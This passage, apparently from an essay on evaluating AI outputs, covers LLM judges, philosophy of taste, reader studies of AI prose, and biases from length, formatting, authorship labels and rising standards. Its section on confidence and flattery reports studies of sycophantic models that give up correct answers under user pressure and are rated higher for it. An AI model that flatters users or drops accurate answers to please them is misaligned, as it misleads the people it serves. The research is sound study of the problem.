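- Judge A sees exactly what people see, including that both ratings are defensible for the 40 replies. But when it has to choose, it says "harmful". It matches people's forced choices on 60 replies.
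- Judge B gets 10 of the 60 clear replies wrong and thinks that only "harmless" is defensible for the other 40. It matches people's forced choices on 90 replies.

The developer picks judge B. But suppose the job is to block every reply that a reasonable person could call harmful. If the developer asks for response sets, judge A matches people's decisions on all 100 replies, and judge B on only 50.

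Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 existing rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that the main cause is wide variation in how judges make forced choices. For example, when a judge had rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" as a reasonable rating ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges.

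The 31% figure is the worst result, and it depends on a modelling assumption. The existing data contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to estimate which other ratings people would have accepted. They repeated the analysis with a range of estimates, and the gap between the two ways of choosing a judge grew as they assumed people would have accepted more ratings.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling evaluators to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. Oortwijn and colleagues suggest an "ambiguous" label, and would have evaluators say what makes the item ambiguous so that the label isn't used to hide unclear guidelines. Where a task can't be made that precise, evaluators should give response sets. These take more effort, but a developer who already has thousands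 of forced choices doesn't have to start again. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

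## Literary merit and other matters of taste

Two evaluators comparing poems, stories or jokes can both read attentively and still disagree about which is better. A "maybe" option doesn't help when each is sure of their answer. Some philosophers have argued for finding better judges, and others for accepting that both evaluators may be right. Blind comparisons of AI and human prose can now test some of these claims.

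### The joint verdict of good judges

The philosopher David Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with a problem familiar to anyone who has written a rubric. Critics all praise elegance and simplicity and condemn coldness, but they disagree about which books have these qualities. He finds the opposite in science, where people who dispute a general claim often discover, once they explain their terms, that they agreed all along.

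Hume concedes to sceptics about taste that beauty is a feeling an object causes in someone's mind, not a quality of the object. A feeling can't be false, because unlike a belief it doesn't refer to anything beyond itself, so "all sentiment is right". This seems to imply that everyone's taste is equally good.

Hardly anyone accepts in practice that all tastes are equal. A critic who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume thinks people believe in the equality of tastes only when they are comparing works of similar merit.

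Hume's explanation is that some qualities in objects naturally produce certain feelings, and that some people notice these qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

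A good judge of art, according to Hume, has five marks:

- *Good sense*: the judge sees how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.
- *Delicacy*: the judge notices small qualities, even when they are mixed with others.
- *Practice*: the judge has long experience of the art in question, and reads a work more than once.
- *Comparison*: the judge knows better and worse works of the same kind.
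- *Freedom from prejudice*: the judge sets aside friendship, enmity and local habits, and takes up the position of the audience for whom the artist made the work.

The "joint verdict" of such judges is the standard of taste, but it leaves two kinds of disagreement unsettled. The first comes from temperament, which differs between people and changes with age, so a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The second comes from culture, because people respond more warmly to the manners of their own time and country. The standard can rank Milton above Ogilby, but it may not settle whether a warm condolence note is better than a brief one.

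Hume's argument is circular if the only way to identify good judges is that they like good books. He answers that whether someone has practice or is prejudiced is a question of fact, even if people dispute the answer. This is partly convincing, since one can ask about a critic's experience and test delicacy with something like the hidden key. But finding the key showed only that the men could taste leather and iron, not that a hint of leather makes wine worse, and people who can't taste it may have no reason to care.

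Hume would probably reply that many people enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, and that admiration for really good work lasts, as it has for Homer. But evaluators can't yet know whether admiration for a story an AI system has just written will last.

### A demand without a proof

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant is more interested in what people claim when they call something beautiful than in who judges well. Someone who calls a flower beautiful expects everyone to agree, as if beauty were a property of the flower, whereas someone who only enjoys its smell does not, since the same smell may give others a headache. But no proof can compel people to agree that something is beautiful. A reader unmoved by a poem that a hundred people praise may begin to doubt their own taste, but the praise can't make them find the poem beautiful. Critics' rules can't either,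 just as someone who likes every ingredient in a dish still has to taste it to know whether they like it.

On Kant's view, neither votes nor rubrics can establish that a story is beautiful. He says that "All tulips are beautiful" is not a judgement of taste, because the speaker has generalized from many such judgements instead of looking at a tulip. An Arena rating for creative writing is also a generalization, since it summarizes what pleased people. Someone can accept the rating without finding any particular story beautiful.

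Kant still has to explain why anyone is entitled to demand agreement. He argues that the pleasure of beauty comes from the free interplay of imagination and understanding, two faculties that everyone has because nobody could know anything without them. *Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste* describes a well-known dilemma for this argument. If the shared faculties are enough to produce the pleasure, every object should seem beautiful, and clearly not every object does. If the pleasure requires something more, people may differ in that respect, and the demand for agreement loses its basis. One version of the argument escapes the dilemma, but only by using a premise that appears nowhere else in Kant's book.

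### Whether both readers can be right

Suppose Ana believes that one story is better than another, and Ben believes that it isn't. Both have read the stories carefully, and there is nothing either could learn that ought to change their mind. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives this situation its name: one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Most people think that such disagreements are common in matters of taste. But Kölbel gives a short proof that they are impossible, which amounts to showing that these three claims can't all be true:

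1. Ana and Ben disagree, because she believes that the story is better and he believes that it isn't.
2. Neither has made a mistake.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.

If the story is better, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does, so one of them has made a mistake. Saying that judgements of taste are neither true nor false doesn't avoid this conclusion, because we can restate the third claim without the word "true", as "it is a mistake to believe that the story is better if it isn't".

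**Realists** reject the second claim and say that Ana or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. The main objection is that people treat taste differently from matters of fact. Kölbel points out that if two people disagree about how many others are in the room, they assume that someone has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for a mistake when they disagree about sardines. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) adds that colour-blind people are cautious about calling things red or green, while people who know that others dislike a food still call it delicious without hesitation.

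Some realists try to keep a sense in which neither party is at fault. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) defends the view that one of them believes something false, but both have formed their beliefs as they should. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could have all the evidence, reason flawlessly and still end up with a false belief. In a murder trial this would be easy to explain, because good evidence can mislead a careful jury. But Ana and Ben can both read the two stories in full, and it is hard to say what could be misleading them.

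**Contextualists** reject the first claim. They think "better" means something like "better by my standards", so Ana and Ben can both be right. MacFarlane objects that they would then disagree no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". A contextualist might answer that people who are talking to each other have a shared standard in mind. But this doesn't cover MacFarlane's disagreement with his younger self, with whom he has never had a conversation. At the age of ten he used to say that fish sticks are delicious, and he now thinks he was wrong.

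**Relativists** change the third claim. Kölbel, for example, holds that it is a mistake to believe something that is untrue *from one's own perspective*. MacFarlane explains why Ana and Ben would still disagree. He argues that whether a judgement is accurate depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Ana and Ben are each right by their own standards, but there are no standards by which both are right.

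Relativism seems to make argument pointless. Ordinary disagreement sometimes gives people a reason to reconsider their views, but *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that the relativist's faultless disagreements never do. MacFarlane suggests that people argue about taste to get others to share theirs, because it is useful to live among people who laugh at the same jokes. That may explain why Ben argues with Ana, but it doesn't give Ana a reason to reconsider her view.

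More examples of conflicting verdicts probably won't settle this dispute. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* observes that philosophers have already used such cases as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism. People who publish scores can say whose standards a score reflects, as contextualists advise, even if contextualism is wrong about what "better" means. One candidate Kölbel mentions is the standard of a society's recognized experts, which is close to the joint verdict of Hume's good judges.

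Everyone in this debate can accept that some disagreements about taste are not faultless. Kölbel gives the example of a man who ranks one film star above another because he has forgotten what the other looked like. A reader who misses the irony in a story makes a similar mistake. So when experienced and inexperienced readers prefer different prose, the inexperienced ones may have missed something.

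### Blind comparisons of AI and human prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both kinds of reader judge the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. They wrote up to 450 words, with no time limit. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

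Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better written excerpt. In another, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 of the 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair. Writers never judged pairs that included their own work.

The results below are odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writers. These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the person's. If readers choose the AI's excerpt 74% of the time, the odds are about 2.8 (0.74/0.26) for the AI and 0.35 (0.26/0.74) for the person, so the ratio is about 8. The table therefore also gives the share of choices that went to the AI,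 which for the prompted models can be calculated from the odds ratio.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 (about 27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (about 57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained readers, style | 0.16 (about 29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (about 51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, trained readers chose the human excerpt as better written nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with each other much more, with a kappa for quality of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Knowing one general reader's choice therefore hardly helped to predict another's on the same pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this low agreement and attributed it to diverse tastes.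 Careless reading could also lower kappa, although the researchers excluded people who rushed or who had an AI write the reasons for their choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on each author's writing. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages, had GPT-4o summarize each passage, and trained the model to write the passage from the summary. They left the passage that the human writers were imitating out of the training data. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost $81 for the median author.

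Once the AI was fine-tuned, the trained readers preferred its excerpts too. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning. The higher a prompted excerpt scored as AI writing on this program, the less often trained readers chose it, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

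The trained readers' agreement on quality also rose, to a kappa of 0.67, although they now chose AI and human excerpts about equally often. In some pairs most of them chose the AI's excerpt and in others the person's, so they must have been responding to something in the particular excerpts.

This is strong evidence about short imitations but weaker evidence about literature, because the human writers were working in someone else's voice and a 450-word passage has little room for plot. The fine-tuned models produced only one excerpt per author, so the comparison rests on 30 AI texts. Newer models might also do better without fine-tuning than the 2024 models did. In a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

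### What readers looked for

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the explanations that the 28 writers and 131 general readers had to give for their choices. General readers often praised an excerpt for flowing well or being easy to follow, and called it "moving" or "beautiful" without saying what made it so. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. The complaint is a fair description of how the sentences felt to read, but it would be a mistake to treat their length as evidence that the imitation didn't resemble Wallace.

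The trained readers wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. Sometimes two of them independently noticed the same thing. In a pair imitating the French writer Annie Ernaux, both faulted one excerpt for explaining the narrator's discomfort among rich people, and both praised the other for letting her say simply that she didn't know what yogurt was. Such agreement may mean that they noticed something real in the writing, but nobody has yet confirmed this independently.

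Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences statistically. They combined five earlier studies, with 1,471 AI and human stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varies. For each reader, they trained a model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had scored higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups according to which features mattered most to the predictions.

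The sorting didn't use the readers' backgrounds, but it largely separated experts from everyone else. The group of mostly ordinary readers gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The group of mostly critics and professional writers gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone. Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

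That doesn't follow from the two profiles alone, since Hume also expected most people to judge differently from good critics. The profiles may also differ partly because the experts and the ordinary readers mostly read different stories. Business students compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. Literary experts compared stories by larger models with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI's 2% of the time. If all the stories in a study are equally easy to read, readability can't predict preferences in that study, even if the readers care about it a lot. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

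### A finer sense or a learned convention

Trained readers may prefer different prose from general readers because they notice more when they read, or because they have learned what people with their education are supposed to admire. A general reader has some reason to take their advice if they notice more, but if they have learned a convention, their verdict matters mainly to others who share it.

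The 28 trained readers have practice and have compared many works, but they may not be free from prejudice. They also wrote the human excerpts, so they were comparing AI prose with the work of writers trained much like themselves. All lived in the United States. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them, and some said that their programmes make writers alike. One said that a programme "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the influence of such programmes.

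These programmes' advice has also changed over time. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of the 1940s and 1950s, and "Find your voice" replaced it in the following decades. When two trained readers both fault an excerpt for explaining too much, they may be noticing a weakness that would bother anyone once they saw it, or they may both be applying the older slogan.

The interviewers showed the writers pairs of excerpts in which the writers themselves, or people judging their work, had preferred the AI's. Several writers lost confidence in their judgement. One said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more original one. Others now said the value of writing lies in the process, or in what it does for the writer. They may have discovered that they care about more than the text, but they also had a motive to change their criterion,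 because the AI had won by the old one. Knowing that a text came from an AI can also influence how people judge it, so what the writers said afterwards is weak evidence about why they chose it.

The reversal after fine-tuning shows that the trained readers were not simply favouring their colleagues' prose. They may still have been following a convention, because the AI had learned from work by the kind of celebrated authors whom writing programmes hold up as models. Fine-tuning also raised the AI's share of choices among general readers, from about 57% to 70% for quality. This is a better sign that the two groups share some standards, because the general readers had never learned the convention, though they may have favoured the AI more for other reasons.

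Several experiments could help to separate the two explanations:

- *Hide a key in the barrel.* Researchers could plant small flaws in good stories, such as a narrator who mentions something she can't yet know, and see who notices. If trained readers find no more of them than general readers do, the claim that they notice more is in trouble. If they find more, it remains open whether the flaws matter.
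- *Point the flaws out.* General readers could learn to spot clichés and then, weeks later, choose between new excerpts in private. If they now prefer the ones with fewer clichés, they were probably missing something before. If they see the clichés and still don't mind them, the trained readers' dislike looks more like a convention.
- *Teach a false rule.* People may change their choices simply because an expert told them to, or, as Kant says, pretend to like something so as not to seem to lack taste. So another group should learn an invented rule with equal conviction, for example that good prose never mentions the weather. If this changes their choices just as much, the lesson on clichés shows only that people are suggestible.
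- *Ask readers with a different training.* If critics who studied other books in another country make the same choices without consulting anyone, an American convention is a less likely explanation.

General readers could also reread the excerpts after a month. Hume warned that a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses a first reading, and that some florid writing pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". If he is right, general readers should like the prompted excerpts less the second time and move towards the trained readers' original choices. A publisher could then use trained readers to predict which books people will want to read twice. If general readers still prefer the AI's prose on a third reading, it will be hard to argue that they liked it only because they had missed something.

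## How personal bias enters evaluation

An evaluator is biased when something irrelevant to the stated criterion systematically influences their judgement. If a researcher asks people which condolence note they would rather receive, those who dislike prayer can reasonably choose a note that doesn't mention it. But if the researcher asks which note states the date more clearly, letting that dislike influence the answer would be a bias. Evaluators may not notice their own bias, so someone else has to test for it.

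### Changing one irrelevant feature

Researchers can test for bias by changing only a feature that is irrelevant to the criterion and checking whether the verdict changes. If evaluators score an answer higher for accuracy when its key words are in bold, the bold type has biased them, because it doesn't affect whether the answer is accurate. A single changed verdict is weak evidence of bias, since people also contradict themselves at random. The verdicts have to shift in the same direction across many outputs or many evaluators.

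*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

Such a test can give a different result from votes on ordinary outputs. In 2,500 comparisons from a data set for training reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. Jargon was less of an advantage in the rewritten pairs. Answers with technical terms probably tend to have other merits too, which would explain part of the preference for them in the ordinary comparisons.

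The test is hard to apply because few features of an answer can change without changing others. One of the short answers in the study says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is supposed to add only padding, but it also mentions jogging and cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, so someone may prefer it for the useful advice. A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra words add nothing the criterion asks for, and someone has to judge whether they do.

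Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on the criterion. Bold type doesn't affect an answer's accuracy, but it can make the answer clearer by helping a tenant find the deadline. Arena's voters have no stated criterion, so nothing in an answer is strictly irrelevant to their votes. This becomes a problem when a buyer treats the votes as evidence of something more specific, such as accuracy.

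### Length, formatting and style control

Arena can't rewrite the answers behind millions of past votes, but it can estimate how much their style mattered. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model. On the scale of Arena's ratings, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

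As before, d is the gap between the two systems' ratings. The new term s is a bonus or penalty for the style of these two answers. It is a weighted sum of their differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. The program estimates the weights from the votes at the same time as the ratings. It divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra words matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

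Suppose systems A and B are compared 1,000 times. In 500 of the comparisons their answers are equally long, and each system wins 250. In the other 500, A's answer is much longer, by the same proportion each time, and A wins 350. A wins 60% of all votes, which would normally put it 70 points ahead. With style control, the best fit is a gap of 0 between the systems and a bonus of 147 points for the longer answer, because A has no advantage when the lengths are equal. But if A's longer answers were also more complete, the adjustment removes credit that A deserved.

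When Li and colleagues applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Response length had by far the largest influence. The researchers acknowledge that longer responses may really be better, for example when a model writes out its reasoning.

Tone is also hard to separate from accuracy. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, reports that answers with a positive tone beat neutral ones about 59% of the time and negative ones 71%. But its example of a negative answer scolds the user for including a needless detail and then gets the user's riddle wrong, so voters could have rejected it for its tone or its error.

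The most detailed study of presentation, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French government's site, in which the user had picked a winner. It measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, and accounted for formatting, length, language and which models had written the answers. Bold text and varied vocabulary stood out. An answer's odds of winning were 11.0% higher for each standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference between two answers) of extra bold text, and 16.8% higher for each standard deviation of more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words.

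These advantages are small for a single vote. If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, 11.0% higher odds raise one answer's chance to 52.6%, and 16.8% higher odds raise it to 53.9%. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of headings and lists, so bold text appeared to raise the odds by 27.0% when the researchers looked at it alone.

Even so, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. On the public site in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and 1st with it, while Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to be near the top.

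Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For the 38 models that also appear in a broad capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the rank correlation with that index (1 would mean the same order) was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 was among the 38, so there is no good evidence that the adjusted rankings track capability better.

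One possible reason is that better models also present their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes real quality along with any bias. The results for length fit this explanation. Among short answers, the odds of winning were 44.6% higher for each standard deviation of extra length, compared with 6.3% among long ones. This could be because voters care about completeness and short answers are more likely to be missing something, but it could also be because voters simply like length up to a point.

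Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after one question and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each system. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that randomly varies the formatting of identical content. The experiment would be a large-scale version of the irrelevant-feature test.

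Averages also hide how much evaluators differ. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), accuracy had the largest effect on users' choices, but 16% of users gave it no weight. When two answers differed only in accuracy, a user with average tastes chose one that scored 10 out of 10 over one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, but 9% of users preferred shorter answers, and 46% disliked emoji.

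### Confidence, flattery and agreement

A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers told models to answer more or less assertively and paid workers to look for errors. The workers missed some factual errors, and their judgements depended on how assertive the answer sounded. However, the instructions affected more than tone, as models told to sound less assertive refused to answer 24% of the time, up from 3.5%. The researchers also had experts check for errors, which makes the result more convincing than the workers' judgements alone.

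If people reward confidence, training on their preferences will make models sound more confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions this as one explanation for why models rarely express doubt. It also cites a study in which people trusted a system more when it expressed medium uncertainty, so sounding more certain doesn't always increase trust.

The evidence on flattery seems contradictory. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

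A likely explanation is that Bharadwaj and colleagues' evaluators were reading answers to other people's questions, so praise for "your insightful question" wasn't directed at them. The 500 people were talking about topics they had chosen themselves. Those who picked the flattering assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a good reason to want to continue a conversation, but a developer would be mistaken to treat the choice as evidence of better advice.

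Arena has the person who made the request judge the answers. That person knows best what they wanted, but any flattery in the answers is also directed at them, which can bias their judgment.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one given no special instructions, and two told to be mildly or strongly flattering. On a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushes for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed questions such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5. The accurate version got 3.66 for respect and the strongly flattering one 4.47. People also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one.

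The questions people discussed had no agreed answer, so the results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The accurate version may also have been less warm, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way it was phrased. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the versions, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

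People also rated the versions with extra flattery no higher than the ordinary one. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as answers validated the user more, which suggests that people like agreement until it becomes obvious.

Evaluators can approve of a political answer that doesn't take their side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people of answers about 20 controversial issues. On every issue, an answer could win high approval from both sides, even though they disagreed strongly about the issue. However, both sides may like an answer because it avoids the question.

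### Beliefs about the author

Researchers can apply the irrelevant-feature test almost perfectly to authorship, because they can change a label without changing the text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Raj and colleagues tried to reduce the penalty by changing the narrator's perspective, describing the AI in human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. Even prize-winning stories by human writers got lower ratings with an AI label.

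In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose between texts instead of rating them. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one anecdote in 99 styles, and Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of them. Participants compared Queneau's version with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

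| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's text | AI models that chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's text by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the AI models, so AI judges have this bias too, and more strongly. For people, part of the effect may be respect for Queneau's famous name, which the labels mentioned. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels, but only with AI models, and found a similar effect.

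One exercise was to tell the story without the letter "e". GPT-4's version used it nine times. When this version was correctly labeled as AI-written, 12 of 31 people chose it, and when it was labeled as human-written, only 6 of 33 did. The samples are small, but a human label doesn't seem to help a text much when readers can see that it breaks the rule.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labeling a story as AI-written. Each of their 254 participants read one of two very short stories by Claude. A line above the story named either a human author or Claude, or the story appeared with no author named. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

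The simplest explanation for why this result differs from the others is that the study was too small. The 6.2% penalty that Raj and colleagues found would lower a rating of 4.72 by about 0.29 points. With about 80 people per label and ratings this spread out, the margin of error for the difference between the two labels is about ±0.44 points. The observed difference of 0.20 is therefore compatible with that penalty and also with no penalty.

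The designs differ as well. Haverals and Martin's participants saw two labels side by side and had to choose, so a slight preference for human work could decide between texts that seemed equally good. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the label was a single line, and 14% of the people recruited couldn't recall it correctly afterwards. Todasco and Cesare excluded these people from the analysis, but the remaining participants may not have thought much about the label either.

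The average penalty for an AI label also depends on who takes part. In Todasco and Cesare's study, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such reluctance. A sample with more enthusiasts would show a smaller average penalty. The penalty could also shrink over time as attitudes change, and Raj and colleagues collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024.

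Even in the small study, the label strongly affected how long people thought the story had taken to write. They guessed about 148 minutes if they thought the author was human, and 6 minutes if they thought it was Claude. Those who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. They may have valued the effort, or assumed that a story they liked took longer to write. Raj and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, that people find AI writing less authentic.

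People's stated opinions of a labelled story may also differ from their behaviour. In an experiment by Martin Abel, 654 people assessed the beginning of a story and said how much they would pay or work to finish it. They rated it lower when it had an AI label, but they spent as long reading it and would pay and work just as much for the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

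Whether the penalty is a bias depends on what evaluators are asked to judge. If they are asked which text better matches a style, who wrote it is irrelevant. But someone who receives a condolence note may reasonably care whether the sender wrote it, because part of its value is the effort the sender made.

### Standards that rise over time

An evaluator's standard can change even if the outputs don't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, such as dated releases that the developer had promised not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5%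 to 23.3% overall.

Voters' preferences between the models were much steadier. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often at the end of the data as in January. The stronger model's share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes, but "both are bad" kept rising long after that share had settled.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter perceives the quality of the two answers as q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept:

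- If both q_A and q_B are below r, the voter chooses "both are bad".
- Otherwise, the voter chooses the better answer.

Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first. A year later, after using better systems, the same voter has a threshold of 7 and rejects both, although the first still seems better than the second. Voters reach an absolute verdict by comparing an answer with a standard they remember, and that standard changes with experience. They don't need to remember a standard to decide which of two answers is better, because both are on the screen.

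Voters' strictness can still affect comparisons. Stricter voters choose a winner for a different set of answer pairs, and the stronger model may win a larger or smaller share of them. The way a platform counts rejections also affects the scores. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, a model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties leads by 70 Elo points. If voters become stricter and it gets 30 wins, 15 losses and 55 ties, its lead shrinks to 53 points, although the voters who choose a winner still prefer it two to one.

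The share rose by 1.90 points a month even among votes from the same internet address, so the rise probably wasn't only due to different people joining Arena. The later newcomers arrived, the more often their first recorded vote was also "both are bad". Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise either, because it remained when Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, type and difficulty of the requests, and it appeared among easy English requests as well. They didn't have the text of the requests, so they can't rule out subtler changes in what users asked. They also can't tell whether voters had raised their standards or were reading more closely and noticing more flaws.

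The models on Arena improved a great deal. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, so someone who looked only at the rejection rate might have concluded that AI had made no progress.

Including a fixed set of reference items in each evaluation can separate changes in a chatbot's quality from changes in its raters' standards. Suppose a housing charity's advisers accept 80% of its chatbot's new answers in January and 75% in June. Each batch also contains the same 50 old answers, of which the advisers accept 40 in January and 35 in June. Acceptance has fallen by 10 percentage points for the old answers but only 5 for the new ones, so the chatbot has probably improved. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 fixed models, using votes on other pairs to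 estimate how much harsher voters had become. With this adjustment, the models' average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A rising standard isn't necessarily a mistake. If people now need more from an assistant, a satisfaction score should reflect that. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing two scores, one using the fixed standard and one using the current standard.

### Matching the remedy to the bias

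Each of these remedies deals with a particular influence and may do nothing about the others:

| Influence | What helps |
|---|---|
| Belief about the author | Hide who or what wrote the output |
| Position on the screen | Show the outputs in random order |
| Formatting | Give all outputs the same format, or vary it at random |
| Confident tone | Check the claims against a record |
| Flattery | Ask someone other than the flattered user to judge |
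| Rising standards | Include fixed reference items in every round |

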